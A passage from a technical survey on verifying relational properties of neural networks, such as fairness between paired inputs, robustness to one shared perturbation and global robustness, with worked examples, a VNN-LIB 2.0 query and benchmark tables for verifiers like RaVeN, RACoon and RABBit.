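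Conversely, suppose N satisfies the property, and take any w in W. The inputs G(w) satisfy Φ because G produces only lists that do, so N's outputs on them satisfy Ψ. The checker then returns a non-negative number, so N′(w) ≥ 0.

The two directions of the equivalence together require G to produce every list that Φ permits and no others. If G missed some permitted lists, the verifier could certify a property that fails on one of them, and if G produced lists that Φ rules out, the verifier could report a false counterexample. When G is exact, any w with N′(w) < 0 gives a genuine counterexample, and running G on w yields its k inputs.

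The theorem does not guarantee that Φ and Ψ express the intended property. For example, Boetius and Leue's formula for monotonicity requires that a chosen score not rise when a chosen input rises, but it leaves all other inputs free. Suppose a bank applies it to the refusal score and the applicant's income. Two applicants with the same income and different debts satisfy Φ in either order, so their scores must be equal, and the score cannot depend on anything except income. Ordinary monotonicity compares applications that agree in everything else. A generator for it takes two incomes p and q and one set of other features, and returns two applications with those features, the first with income min(p, q) and the second with income max(p, q). S is the refusal score of the first application minus that of the second.

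Boetius and Leue's description of how to keep a coordinate within its limits also swaps the minimum and the maximum. Taken literally, it would set every coordinate to its upper limit. Such mistakes are easy to make, and a verifier would check the wrong property without any sign that it was wrong.

### Dependency fairness worked through

Suppose a lender's classifier takes as inputs the applicant's sex s (1 for a man, 2 for a woman) and income x (from 0 to 10, in units of $10,000). The score for approval is ReLU(x − s), and the score for refusal is always 3. The lender approves when the margin of approval over refusal, m = ReLU(x − s) − 3, is positive.

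The protected attribute has two values, so k is 2. Boetius and Leue take W to be the whole domain and let G overwrite the attribute. G multiplies s by 0, then adds 1 for the first copy and 2 for the second:

G(s, x) = ((1, x), (2, x)).

This map is affine, so it needs no ReLUs. It is also exact, because every pair that satisfies Φ consists of a man and a woman with the same income x, and G produces that pair from any point of W with income x.

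Ψ requires some class to win in both copies. In general, S takes each class's smallest margin over any rival in any copy, and returns the largest of these numbers. With two classes, and with m₁ and m₂ as the approval margins of the man and the woman, this becomes

S = max(min(m₁, m₂), min(−m₁, −m₂)).

The first minimum is positive when the lender approves both applicants, and the second when it refuses both.

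| Income | m₁ (man) | m₂ (woman) | S | Decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $30,000 | −1 | −2 | 1 | Both refused |
| $45,000 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | Man approved, woman refused |
| $80,000 | 4 | 3 | 3 | Both approved |

S is negative at every income between $40,000 and $50,000, so a complete verifier will find a counterexample there. At exactly $40,000, the man's two scores are equal and S is 0, so the tie counts as agreement with the woman's refusal. A real system has to break the tie, and if it approves the man, the two decisions differ even though S is not negative.

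Boetius and Leue left the experimental evaluation to future work. They suggested using the verifier α,β-CROWN because it already accepted networks whose computation branches and merges, as it does in N′.

### What the copies cost

In an exact mixed-integer program, each ReLU that can change sign needs a binary variable. If N has n ReLUs, k copies need up to k × n such variables, and G and S may add more. ACAS Xu, a family of networks that advise aircraft on turns to avoid collisions, is a common test for verifiers. Each network has 300 ReLUs, so a pair property needs up to 600 variables, and universal robustness on ten inputs needs up to 3,000. Each variable can double the number of cases, so adding a second copy can square that number.

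The checker can also be large. For dependency fairness with ten classes and an attribute with five values, the formula for S takes 449 ReLUs if the network compares two numbers at a time. Verifying five copies together may not be the most efficient approach. When there are no ties, the verifier could instead check the ten pairs of values separately. For a network with 300 ReLUs, the copies would contribute at most 600 variables to each of the ten problems. Together, these problems have far fewer cases than one problem with 1,500 such variables.

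These counts are upper limits. In sample-wise robustness, the small box fixes the sign for many units, but the box for a property over all possible inputs is the whole domain, which usually leaves more units undecided. Boetius and Leue recall that researchers in 2017 found global robustness infeasible to verify with the tools of the time. Specialised methods have since succeeded on some networks. They suggest this may be because networks in practice use far fewer combinations of active and inactive units than they could.

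Verifying even a single run can take too long. Ladner and colleagues describe six image classifiers trained in a way that was meant to make robustness provable. α,β-CROWN had 1,000 seconds for each task and ran out of time on 2,994 of 60,000 robustness tasks, and on 14% of the tasks for the hardest network.

Approximate bounds take less computation, but they can lose the link between the inputs. Suppose the lender changes the approval score to ReLU(x − 1) for everyone. The classifier now ignores sex, so m₁ = m₂ at every income and S is never negative. A verifier that bounds each copy separately finds that m₁ and m₂ each lie between −3 and 6. These ranges allow m₁ to be 6 while m₂ is −3, so the lower bound on S is −3 and the verifier cannot prove that the classifier is fair.

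This proof works if the verifier splits the range of incomes at $40,000, because neither margin is positive below that income and neither is negative above it. With more features, splitting may never be enough. Suppose the lender approves applicants whose income exceeds their debts. The boundary is then a diagonal line across the square of possible incomes and debts. The line crosses some boxes however finely the verifier divides the square, and in those boxes the separate ranges still allow one approval and one refusal.

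A linear relaxation of the whole product network keeps part of the link, because it bounds both copies in terms of the same w. In the lender's new classifier, the input to the ReLU is z = x − 1, which lies between −1 and 9. The upper line for the ReLU is 0.9z + 0.9, and the best lower line for comparing the copies is 0.9z. Both copies have the same z, so subtracting the lower line from the upper line cancels z and proves that the two outputs differ by at most 0.9. Separate ranges would allow a difference of 9, and the true difference is 0. In a deeper network, many units contribute such errors, and later layers can amplify them. Methods that bound the difference between the copies directly keep more of the link.

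### A query language for several runs

Version 1.0 of VNN-LIB, the verification competition's language, could describe only one run of a network, so anyone who wanted to verify a property of two runs first had to merge two copies of the network into one. Even some properties of a single run required changes to the network. According to Ladner and colleagues, the LinearizeNN benchmark adds a connection that carries the inputs through to the outputs, because its condition refers to both.

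Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026), in *VNN-LIB 2.0*, identify two drawbacks of merging. It prevents a solver from sharing bounds between the copies, and the file the solver verifies is no longer the one deployed. Version 2.0 lets a query declare several networks and state that two of them are the same. Daggitt (2025) announced this version in December 2025, in *Release of Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB standard*, and Roy and colleagues published the theory behind it in May 2026.

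The following query asks whether the lender's classifier violates dependency fairness. A complete file would begin with a line that gives the language version.

```
(declare-network f
  (declare-input X real [1,2])
  (declare-output Y real [1,2]))

(declare-network f_copy
  (equal-to f)
  (declare-input U real [1,2])
  (declare-output V real [1,2]))

(assert (== X[0,0] 1.0))
(assert (== U[0,0] 2.0))
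(assert (>= X[0,1] 0.0))
(assert (<= X[0,1] 10.0))
(assert (== X[0,1] U[0,1]))
(assert (or
  (and (> Y[0,0] Y[0,1]) (< V[0,0] V[0,1]))
  (and (< Y[0,0] Y[0,1]) (> V[0,0] V[0,1]))))
```

X and U are the two applications, each with sex in position 0 and income in position 1. Y and V hold the scores for approval and refusal. The query describes a counterexample, in which a man and a woman with the same income get opposite decisions. The solver looks for values of X and U that make every assertion true. For the lender's original classifier, X = (1, 4.5) and U = (2, 4.5) satisfy them all. If no such values exist, the query is unsatisfiable, which proves the property. The assertions replace both G and S, so whoever writes the query does not have to build any minima or maxima.

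The `equal-to` line requires both declarations to refer to the same model file. A similar keyword, `isomorphic-to`, is for networks with the same structure but different weights, such as a network before and after retraining. Roy and colleagues expect these declarations to make verification much more efficient because solvers can transfer bounds from one network to the other, but they give no measurements. Sharing bounds also does not restore the relation between values in the two runs. A solver may reuse the fact that a ReLU's output lies between 0 and 9 in both copies, but it cannot conclude from this that the two outputs are equal.

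Version 1.0 also lacked a formal grammar, and solvers had implemented incompatible variants of the standard. Version 2.0 has a formal semantics, which defines the exact mathematical meaning of each query. Roy and colleagues formalised these definitions in the proof assistant Agda to check that they are consistent. A query refers to a network in a separate file, usually in the ONNX format, which has no formal semantics. The standard therefore lists what any network format must supply, including the function that each model computes, and defines the meaning of a query in terms of what the format supplies.

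The type `real` in the query lets the solver use exact real arithmetic, as many solvers already do. A guarantee about the arithmetic used in deployment requires a type such as `float32`.

### Support in tools and benchmarks

A tool can read the new format without supporting several runs, since the standard lets a solver declare that it accepts only single-network queries. Some tools do the reduction automatically. CAISAR, a platform that translates specifications into queries for verifiers, can merge several networks and parts of the specification into one network file, but only for certain patterns. Agate, a verifier still at an early stage when it entered the 2026 competition, turns the network and the query into a single model. PyRAT, which came third, extended its support to queries with several networks and uses bounds that can represent relations between the networks.

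All 24 benchmarks in the competition's main track were written in both versions of the language, so none depended on the new features. One of them, NN4Sys, still includes monotonicity over pairs of inputs, along with limits on prediction error. α,β-CROWN proved all 194 NN4Sys tasks, which suggests that merged networks can be practical for some properties of input pairs.

Four of the six benchmarks in the second track were available only in version 2.0. Ladner and colleagues do not describe these four, but the names of two suggest comparisons between runs or networks. On "monotonic ACAS Xu", four tools found counterexamples for all 50 tasks and a fifth found them for 47, so this benchmark tested the search for counterexamples but not the ability to prove a pair property. On "isomorphic ACAS Xu", α,β-CROWN proved 46 tasks and refuted the other four, while PyRAT proved 40 and refuted none. If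 "isomorphic" has the same meaning here as the keyword in the language, these proofs compare two networks with different weights, not two runs of the same network. None of the benchmarks that Ladner and colleagues describe concerns fairness or universal perturbations.

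## Proofs for a fixed set of inputs under one shared perturbation

The two-input example from Banerjee and colleagues is small enough to draw the perturbations that make the classifier misclassify each input. An attacker adds the same perturbation v = (v₁, v₂) to (14, 11) and to (11, 14). Each coordinate of v lies between −6 and 6, so the allowed perturbations form a square.

The perturbations that fool (14, 11) form a tiny triangle at the corner (−6, 6), where that input's margin is −2. Those that fool (11, 14) satisfy v₁ − v₂ > 3 and form a larger triangle at the opposite corner (6, −6), where the margin is −18. This larger triangle fills 28% of the square. A verifier that treats the inputs separately can only establish whether each triangle is empty. Neither is, so it guarantees an accuracy of 0. But the triangles don't overlap, so the worst-case universal accuracy is 50%.

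The worst-case accuracy is 50% only if ties count as correct. If ties counted as errors, it would be 0, because both inputs are ties under v = (−2, 2). The input (11, 14) is a tie even before any perturbation.

With k images there are k such regions in the space of perturbations, and the worst-case universal accuracy depends on how many of them can share a point. In a real network the regions are too complicated to compute, so a verifier can enclose each one in a simpler shape. If at most 30 of 100 shapes overlap at any point, then at most 30 of the regions do, which proves an accuracy of at least 70%. The proof fails if the shapes overlap too much, even when the regions inside them do not.

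### Linear bounds in the shared perturbation

Zeng, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Robustness Certification Against Universal Perturbations*, enclose the regions with the linear bounds that ordinary verifiers already compute. They hold each image fixed and treat v as the variable. For image i and a rival class j, linear relaxation then gives a bound of the form

margin of image i over class j ≥ Lᵢⱼ · v + aᵢⱼ, for every allowed v.

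Here Lᵢⱼ has one coefficient for each pixel, and aᵢⱼ is the value of the bound when there is no perturbation. A perturbation can fool image i only if at least one of the image's bounds is zero or negative. For a single rival class, the perturbations that make the bound zero or negative are the part of the box on one side of a flat boundary.

An ordinary verifier would now take the worst v for each bound, which gives aᵢⱼ − ε‖Lᵢⱼ‖₁, where ‖·‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients. This discards which v was the worst. Zeng and colleagues keep v in the problem and use a mixed-integer program to find the single v for which the fewest images have only positive bounds. If 79 out of 100 images have only positive bounds under that v, no allowed perturbation fools more than 21.

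For each image, the program needs one binary variable to record whether the image counts as correct and one per rival class to mark the smallest bound. With 100 images and ten classes, that is 1,000 binary variables, regardless of how many neurons the network has.

Zeng and colleagues tested the method on MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes). They used 100 random images at a time and averaged the results over three repetitions. The table gives the certified accuracy on three ordinarily trained MNIST networks, first when each image is verified separately and then when the images share one perturbation. A limit of 6/255 means each pixel may change by at most 6 of 255 brightness steps.

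| Limit on each pixel | Conv-small | Conv-4-layer | Conv-big |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 94.0% → 95.0% | 93.3% → 95.3% | 41.7% → 45.3% |
| 6/255 | 80.7% → 86.3% | 69.0% → 78.7% | 6.7% → 8.7% |
| 8/255 | 52.3% → 63.3% | 40.7% → 52.0% | 0% → 0% |

The method never certifies less than separate verification with the same bounds. It helps most when separate verification proves roughly half of the images, and it can add little when nearly all of them are already proved. In a large network the relaxation errors build up over the layers, and the bounds can become so loose that they are negative for almost every v. The enclosing shapes then fill nearly the whole box, so they overlap whether or not the images share a weakness. This is a likely reason for Conv-big's zeros, since it has seven layers with weights and the other two networks have four each.

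On CIFAR-10 the gains were smaller. For a residual network called ResNet-2B, certified accuracy rose from 28.7% to 33.0% at a limit of 3/255. For the larger ResNet-4B, it rose from 51.0% to 54.7% at 1/255. At 3/255, ResNet-4B's certified accuracy was 0 with either method.

Zeng and colleagues do not report running times, but Banerjee and Singh timed the method on their own benchmarks, where it took between 0.9 and 3.5 seconds for a set of 10 or 20 images. All these results apply only to the images in the set, although Zeng and colleagues also prove a theorem that extends them to a population, with a stated probability of error.

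The method cannot prove the two-input example. Write m₁ for the margin of (14, 11) and m₂ for the margin of (11, 14). With the relaxation that Banerjee and colleagues used for this comparison, the bounds are approximately

m₁ ≥ 2.75 + 1.36v₁ − 1.31v₂

m₂ ≥ −13.44 − 1.86v₁ + 1.31v₂.

At v = (−0.16, 6) both bounds are about −5.3, so the program cannot rule out that this perturbation fools the classifier on both inputs. The actual margins there are both 0. The program uses the same v for both runs, but it computed the bounds for each run separately.

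### Bounds on the difference between two runs

Banerjee and colleagues' verifier, RaVeN, tracks the link between runs inside the network as well. For every neuron, its DiffPoly component computes a difference bound, which is a proven range for the neuron's value in one run minus its value in the other.

Differences between two runs pass through an affine layer without loss. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs plus a constant. The constant cancels when one run is subtracted from the other, so the difference in the neuron's output is the same weighted sum of the differences in the previous layer's outputs. Only the nonlinear units need a relaxation.

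Let d be the difference between a ReLU's inputs in the two runs, and D the difference between its outputs. A ReLU never reverses the order of two numbers and never moves them further apart, so D always lies between 0 and d. If the verifier has already proved that d lies between ℓ and h, it can use these linear bounds:

- If ℓ ≥ 0, then 0 ≤ D ≤ d.
- If h ≤ 0, then d ≤ D ≤ 0.
- If ℓ < 0 < h, then ℓ(h − d)/(h − ℓ) ≤ D ≤ h(d − ℓ)/(h − ℓ).

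For example, if d lies between −1 and 3, the bounds on D are 0.25(d − 3) and 0.75(d + 1). At d = 0 they allow any D from −0.75 to 0.75, although the true value is 0. Tighter bounds may be possible when the sign of the ReLU's input is known in one or both runs. If both inputs are always positive, then D = d, and if both are always negative, then D = 0.

These rules are enough to prove the two-input example by hand. From an input (p, q), the network computes u = ReLU(p − q) and w = ReLU(q − 2p). The margin is 2(u − w) for (14, 11) and 2(w − u) for (11, 14). Whatever v is, the perturbed version of (14, 11) minus the perturbed version of (11, 14) is (3, −3). The inputs to u therefore differ by 3 − (−3) = 6, and the inputs to w differ by −3 − 2 × 3 = −9. If u₁ and w₁ belong to the run on (14, 11), and u₂ and w₂ to the run on (11, 14), the rules give

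0 ≤ u₁ − u₂ ≤ 6 and −9 ≤ w₁ − w₂ ≤ 0.

The sum of the two margins is 2(u₁ − u₂) − 2(w₁ − w₂), which is at least 0. The margins therefore cannot both be negative, so no perturbation fools both inputs. Separate ranges for u₁ and u₂ would not have been enough to prove this, because u₁ lies between 0 and 15 and u₂ between 0 and 9, which allows u₁ − u₂ to be as low as −9.

Difference bounds also give the exact answer for the lender whose classifier ignores sex. The ReLU receives the same input for the man and the woman, so d = 0 and therefore D = 0. The linear relaxation of the whole product network allowed their outputs to differ by 0.9.

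RaVeN instead collects linear constraints on every layer, adds the difference bounds for every pair of runs, and passes everything to a mixed-integer solver. Only the condition on the outputs needs integer variables, about 11 per image for a network with ten classes. Banerjee and colleagues measured what each step contributes in the two-input example. The solver minimizes the larger of the two margins over v, and the proof succeeds if the result is not negative. With one linear bound per margin, the result is −5.306. Keeping the constraints of every layer raises it to −1.564, partly because the solver can then use two lower bounds for each ReLU at once. Adding the difference bounds raises it to 0, which is the true value.

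The main experiments used 20 random sets of five images for each setting. On a CIFAR-10 network with 60,000 parameters, trained to make proofs easier, RaVeN certified an average accuracy of 37% at a perturbation limit of 8/255. Separate verification and the method of Zeng and colleagues both certified close to 0. Without the difference bounds, RaVeN certified 15%, so those bounds contributed more than half of the gain. The largest gain on MNIST was 53 percentage points, on a network of the same size.

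Stronger verifiers for single runs did not close the gap. On the same CIFAR-10 network and at the same limit, α,β-CROWN certified 16% and MN-BaB, another branch-and-bound verifier, certified 25%. Banerjee and colleagues gave each verifier two minutes per image. Neither verifier uses the fact that the perturbation is shared.

On that network, RaVeN took an average of 8.4 seconds for five images, compared with 0.5 seconds for the method of Zeng and colleagues and 40 seconds for α,β-CROWN. On two CIFAR-10 networks with more than two million parameters, RaVeN took 185 and 200 seconds, most of it in the solver. The number of pairs is also an obstacle, because each pair needs its own difference analysis and constraints. Five images make 10 pairs, and 50 images make 1,225.

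### Choosing the bounds for all runs together

RACoon, by Banerjee and Singh, avoids the constraints on every layer. Like the method of Zeng and colleagues, it uses linear bounds in v, but it chooses them by considering all the runs together.

Suppose that the margin of each of n inputs has a lower bound Lᵢ · v + aᵢ. Give each bound a weight λᵢ, where the weights are not negative and add up to 1. A weighted average is never larger than the largest of the numbers in it. If the weighted average of the bounds is non-negative for a given v, then at least one of the bounds is non-negative, and the network classifies at least one input correctly. It therefore suffices to find the smallest value that the average can take over all allowed v, which is

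Σλᵢaᵢ − ε‖ΣλᵢLᵢ‖₁.

The first term is the average with no perturbation. The second is the most a perturbation can subtract from it. Each coordinate of v can vary independently between −ε and ε, so the attacker sets it to whichever end lowers the average. This subtracts ε times the absolute value of that coordinate's combined coefficient.

For example, let L₁ = (1, 0), L₂ = (−1, 0), a₁ = a₂ = 0.05 and ε = 0.1. Taken separately, each bound can fall to 0.05 − 0.1 = −0.05, so neither input is provably safe. Weighting each bound by ½ cancels the coefficients and gives a joint bound of 0.05. A perturbation that lowers one bound raises the other by the same amount, so it cannot make both negative.

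Banerjee and Singh prove that this step loses no precision. For fixed linear bounds, the best weights give a non-negative value exactly when, for every allowed v, at least one of the bounds is non-negative. In the two-input example, the best weights are about 0.58 and 0.42, and the formula gives −5.3, the same as the program of Zeng and colleagues. With fixed bounds, the formula therefore has no advantage over the program for checking whether one perturbation can fool every input.

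The advantage is that the bounds do not have to stay fixed. The lower line for a ReLU that can change sign may have any slope between 0 and 1, and the slope that is best for one run by itself can be useless for the set. Suppose v is a single number between −1 and 1, and two images have the margins

m₁ = ReLU(v + 0.5) − 0.2 and m₂ = 0.3 − v.

If the lower line for the ReLU has slope α, the bound on m₁ is α(v + 0.5) − 0.2. A verifier run on this image alone sets α = 0, which gives a bound of −0.2, the lowest value m₁ can take. But this bound is negative for every v, including those above 0.3, where m₂ is also negative. With α = 1, the bound on m₁ is v + 0.3. Its lowest value is −0.7, which is much worse for this image alone, but it is negative only when v is below −0.3. No v is both below −0.3 and above 0.3, so no perturbation fools the classifier on both images. With equal weights, the joint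 bound is 0.3.

RACoon adjusts all the slopes and weights together by gradient ascent, which repeatedly changes them in the direction that raises the joint bound. The search may miss the best values, but the proof is still sound because every permitted choice gives a valid bound. Banerjee and Singh compared this with separate tuning on one pair of images for each of four networks. Joint tuning proved in all four cases that no single perturbation made the network misclassify both images, while separate tuning proved this in none, even when its bounds were used in the exact linear program.

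Tuning the slopes is not enough to prove the two-input example, however. At v = (−2, 2), the bound on m₁ is at most −1.33 and the bound on m₂ is at most −6 for any slopes between 0 and 1. The remaining error comes from the upper lines, whose slopes cannot be tuned. Difference bounds can therefore prove some properties that tuned slopes cannot.

To prove an accuracy, and not only that at least one image is classified correctly, RACoon would ideally tune the bounds for every subset of the images, but 20 images have more than a million subsets. It therefore first sets aside the images that an ordinary verifier can prove robust. From the rest, it selects those that came closest to a proof, usually no more than ten, and tunes the bounds only for small subsets of them. A mixed-integer program like that of Zeng and colleagues then combines all the bounds. With nine rival classes for each image,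 n images also have 9ⁿ combinations of rivals, and RACoon tunes the bounds for only some of these.

Banerjee and Singh used 20 images at a time for MNIST and 10 for CIFAR-10, and averaged the results over ten random sets. The table shows some of the certified accuracies. "Fixed bounds" refers to the method of Zeng and colleagues, and "certified" training means training designed to make proofs easier. Pixel values run from 0 to 1.

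| Network | Training | ε | Separate | Fixed bounds | RACoon | RACoon's time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ConvSmall | Standard | 0.08 | 38.5% | 48.0% | 54.0% | 5.2 s |
| MNIST, ConvSmall | Certified (COLT) | 0.15 | 69.0% | 69.0% | 85.5% | 2.7 s |
| MNIST, ConvBig | Certified (DiffAI) | 0.20 | 81.5% | 81.5% | 91.5% | 7.6 s |
| CIFAR-10, ConvSmall | Standard | 1/255 | 52.0% | 55.0% | 58.0% | 7.2 s |
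| CIFAR-10, IBPSmall | Certified (IBP) | 6/255 | 17.0% | 17.0% | 39.0% | 6.8 s |
| CIFAR-10, ConvBig | Certified (DiffAI) | 3/255 | 17.0% | 20.0% | 25.0% | 11.9 s |

The gains over fixed bounds range from 3 to 22 percentage points, and the largest are on networks with certified training. The method can also prove a limit on the number of errors in reading a string of binary digits when a faulty device distorts every digit in the same way. For one MNIST network and ten strings of 20 digits, RACoon proved that the classifier misreads an average of at most 3 digits per string, compared with 11 for fixed bounds.

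Part of RACoon's advantage over fixed bounds comes from tuning, which also helps when a verifier tunes each run separately. Banerjee and Singh found that joint tuning was more precise than separate tuning when the bounds from each went into the same kind of program.

### Splitting the runs into cases

RaVeN and RACoon relax each ReLU once and do not refine the relaxation. *Relational Verification Leaps Forward with RABBit* (Suresh, Banerjee and Singh, 2024) added branch and bound. Its verifier, RABBit, splits ReLUs into their two linear cases in two ways.

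One way, called strong bounding, works on the product network. It splits selected ReLUs from all the runs and applies RACoon's joint bound in each resulting case. If the joint bound is non-negative in every case, no perturbation fools every image in the set. This can prove the two-input example, because once the verifier has split both ReLUs in both runs, the linear bounds are exact in each case and the smallest joint bound is 0.

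The numbers of cases for each run multiply together, which limits how many ReLUs the verifier can split. Suppose it has time for 1,024 cases and the set has five images. Since 4⁵ = 1,024, it can consider only four cases per run, which come from splitting two ReLUs. If it branched on each run separately, it could examine about 205 cases per run in the same time.

The other way, strong branching, therefore treats the runs separately but keeps a bound that is useful for the whole set. It takes a bound L · v + a that RACoon has tuned jointly, leaves the coefficients L unchanged, and uses branch and bound to prove a larger constant a. This moves the flat boundary closer to the true region without tilting it. The result is one linear bound however many cases the verifier examines, so the final mixed-integer program stays small. In the two-input example, this could raise the constants from 2.75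 to 3.75 and from −13.44 to −9.69. The joint bound would improve from −5.3 to −3.1, which is still not enough for a proof.

RABBit combines the linear bounds from strong branching with the results of strong bounding in one program. Strong branching improves the bounds, while strong bounding proves that every perturbation leaves at least one image in a given subset correctly classified. If RABBit has proved this for images 1 and 2, and also for images 3 and 4, then every perturbation leaves at least two of the four correctly classified.

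Suresh and colleagues tested RABBit on nine networks, using ten random sets of 50 images per network. Every verifier had up to 50 minutes per set. The table compares RABBit with RACoon and with the best of five verifiers that treat the images separately.

| Network | Training | ε | Best separate verifier | RACoon | RABBit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ConvSmall | Standard | 1/255 | 62.2% | 45.4% | 65.4% |
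| CIFAR-10, ConvSmall | Certified (DiffAI) | 5/255 | 55.0% | 51.6% | 59.8% |
| CIFAR-10, ConvBig | Certified (DiffAI) | 2/255 | 61.6% | 54.8% | 63.0% |
| MNIST, ConvSmall | Standard | 0.07 | 84.2% | 60.6% | 84.8% |
| MNIST, ConvSmall | Certified (SABR) | 0.15 | 60.2% | 45.8% | 63.4% |
| MNIST, ConvSmall | Certified (CITRUS) | 0.15 | 73.0% | 44.6% | 74.6% |

On all nine networks, RABBit certified between 0.6 and 4.8 percentage points more than the best separate verifier. Suresh and colleagues also tracked the results over time on three CIFAR-10 networks. RABBit was ahead of α,β-CROWN throughout, so its lead there did not depend on the time limit. The last network in the table comes from CITRUS, a training method aimed specifically at universal perturbations.

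RACoon did worse than α,β-CROWN on all nine networks, although α,β-CROWN ignores the link between the runs. On the MNIST network trained with CITRUS, RACoon certified 28 points less. It finishes after one round of bounding, so it does not use the extra time, and many of the images it leaves unproved are robust by themselves. A user with a minute per image would gain more from branching than from a relational method that does not branch.

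This seems to conflict with RaVeN's result of 37%, compared with 16% for α,β-CROWN. However, the networks, perturbation limits and set sizes were different, and all of these affect how useful the link is. Branching on single runs can at best prove every image that is individually robust. Any further accuracy has to come from requiring the attacker to use one perturbation for all the images. There is little further accuracy to prove when few images have adversarial examples of their own, but when many do, a relational method with tight enough bounds can prove much more.

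### What the certified figures cover

The percentages from the different experiments are not directly comparable, even for the same network and the same ε, because the sets have different sizes. If we divide 50 images into ten sets of five and verify each set, the attacker can use a different perturbation for each set. The average worst-case accuracy over the ten sets can then be lower than the worst-case accuracy on all 50 images together, but never higher. With sets of one image, this average is the share of images that are individually robust. Suresh and colleagues indeed found that RABBit certified a higher accuracy with larger sets. They also left out images that the network misclassifies without perturbation, so their figures are shares of the correctly classified images.

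A certified accuracy limits the total number of errors without identifying any particular image as safe. In the two-input example, the network always classifies at least one input correctly, but the attacker can choose which one it gets wrong. The guarantee is useful if the damage depends on the total number of errors, as it might when an attacker wants to disrupt a whole stream of images. It offers less protection if a single error on a particular image would be serious.

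None of the four methods is complete, so if one certifies an accuracy of 30%, the lowest accuracy that any perturbation can cause may be much higher. RABBit adds branch and bound but is still incomplete, because it examines only some subsets of the images and only as many cases as time permits.

The networks are also small by current standards. The largest in RaVeN's experiments had 2.5 million parameters. Banerjee and Singh write that RACoon does not scale to networks trained on larger datasets such as ImageNet, and Suresh and colleagues acknowledge the same limit for RABBit. For Zeng and colleagues, the main obstacle is the amount of computation needed to find the linear bounds, which their method requires before it can start on the mixed-integer program. None of the four methods can therefore yet handle the ImageNet classifiers on which researchers first demonstrated universal perturbations.

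The limit on perturbation size also excludes some practical attacks. A patch on a road sign changes a few pixels completely, whereas these certificates cover small changes to every pixel. A box large enough to contain the patch would also contain perturbations that replace the whole image, which no useful classifier could withstand.

Zeng and colleagues encountered the same problem with backdoor attacks, in which an attacker manipulates the training data so that a chosen pattern, the trigger, later causes the network to give a chosen class. The trigger acts as a universal perturbation. When they planted a faint trigger of size 5/255 in an MNIST network, the certified accuracy fell sharply even at perturbation limits below 5/255, which did not happen when the same network was trained on clean data. A standard trigger, which can turn a black pixel white, left the certified accuracy about the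 same as for a clean network, so a certificate for small perturbations did not reveal that backdoor.

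## Proofs over every pair of nearby inputs

Global robustness lets both inputs in a pair vary, so a proof of it also covers inputs that nobody has collected yet. A certificate for 50 photographs does not cover a new one.

Proving a property for every pair of nearby inputs is harder than proving sample-wise robustness, partly because there is no known correct class. To prove sample-wise robustness on an image of a digit, a verifier shows that nine margins stay positive. For two arbitrary inputs, it must rule out every combination of different classes, and ten classes make 90 ordered combinations. The region is also much larger, so fewer ReLUs keep the same sign throughout it. In two copies of a network with 2,068 ReLUs in total, Fukuda and colleagues found that on average 17 could change sign when an eighth of the input coordinates could vary, and 406 when all of them could. Cutting the domain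 into small boxes doesn't solve this for images, because even halving the range of each of 784 pixels gives 2⁷⁸⁴ boxes.

Most verification benchmarks don't require properties to hold everywhere in the input space. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes the cersyve benchmark as unusual because it does. Its nine control tasks have between two and six input dimensions.

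### Two copies linked at every neuron

*Efficient Global Robustness Certification of Neural Networks via Interleaving Twin-Network Encoding* (Wang, Huang and Zhu, 2022) proves global robustness, allowing scores to differ by up to a tolerance. An ordinary product network links its two copies only at the inputs and outputs. The interleaving encoding also links them at every hidden neuron, using a variable for the difference between the neuron's values in the two runs. RaVeN later used the linear bounds on ReLU differences from this paper.

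Their example has two inputs, p and q, each between −1 and 1:

u = ReLU(p + 0.5q), w = ReLU(q − 0.5p), output = ReLU(u − w).

Each input may differ by up to 0.1 between the runs. If the runs are considered separately, u and w each lie between 0 and 1.5, so the output does too, and the two outputs could differ by 1.5. With the links, the inputs to u and to w each differ by at most 0.1 + 0.05 = 0.15. A ReLU never moves two numbers further apart, so u − w differs by at most 0.3, and so does the output. The true maximum is 0.2. The bound is too high because u and w cannot both reach their worst case. Raising u by 0.15 requires raising both p and q, which cannot lower w. A linear relaxation that keeps track of p and q gives a bound of 0.275. Without the links at hidden neurons, the same relaxation allows differences from −2.85 to 1.5.

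For larger networks, the method goes layer by layer and solves a small optimisation problem for each neuron, covering only the two or three layers just before it. It relaxes most ReLUs and keeps an exact description only for those with the largest possible relaxation error.

Wang and colleagues compared the new method with exact methods on networks that predict a car's fuel consumption. The exact mixed-integer program took 74 seconds for 32 hidden neurons and did not finish within 24 hours for 64. The new method took 5 seconds for 32 neurons and 50 seconds for 64. On the networks with 8 to 32 neurons, where the exact answer is known, its bounds were 13% to 40% too high.

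The largest network, an MNIST digit classifier, had 5,824 hidden neurons. In 3.5 hours the method proved that changing every pixel by up to 2/255 changes one of the scores by at most 1.52. A search for bad perturbations around the images in the dataset found a change of 0.52, so the true maximum lies between these figures. If every score had a bound of about 1.5, only images with margins above about 3 would be certain to keep their class.

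The bound needs no such conversion in a simulated cruise-control system, where a network estimates the distance to the car ahead from a camera image. Wang and colleagues proved that a perturbation of 2/255 changes the estimate by at most 0.0568. They added 0.0730, the network's largest error on the images in their dataset, to get a total error of 0.1298. A separate analysis of the controller showed that the car stays safe if the error is at most 0.14. This argument is only partly a proof, since 0.0730 was measured on a finite set of images and the error on a new image could be larger. In more than 1,000 minutes of simulation with adversarial perturbations of 2/255, the error stayed below 0.14. At 10/255, about 17% of the simulations reached an unsafe state.

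### Splitting on the sign of a difference

These linear bounds on D, the difference between a ReLU's outputs in the two runs, are loose when the input difference d can be either positive or negative. For d between −1 and 3, the possible pairs (d, D) fill two triangles with a total area of 5, but the bounding lines enclose an area of 8.

Fukuda and colleagues' verifier, SABRE, uses branch and bound and splits on the sign of d. Each case then contains one triangle, which linear bounds describe exactly, so the extra area disappears.

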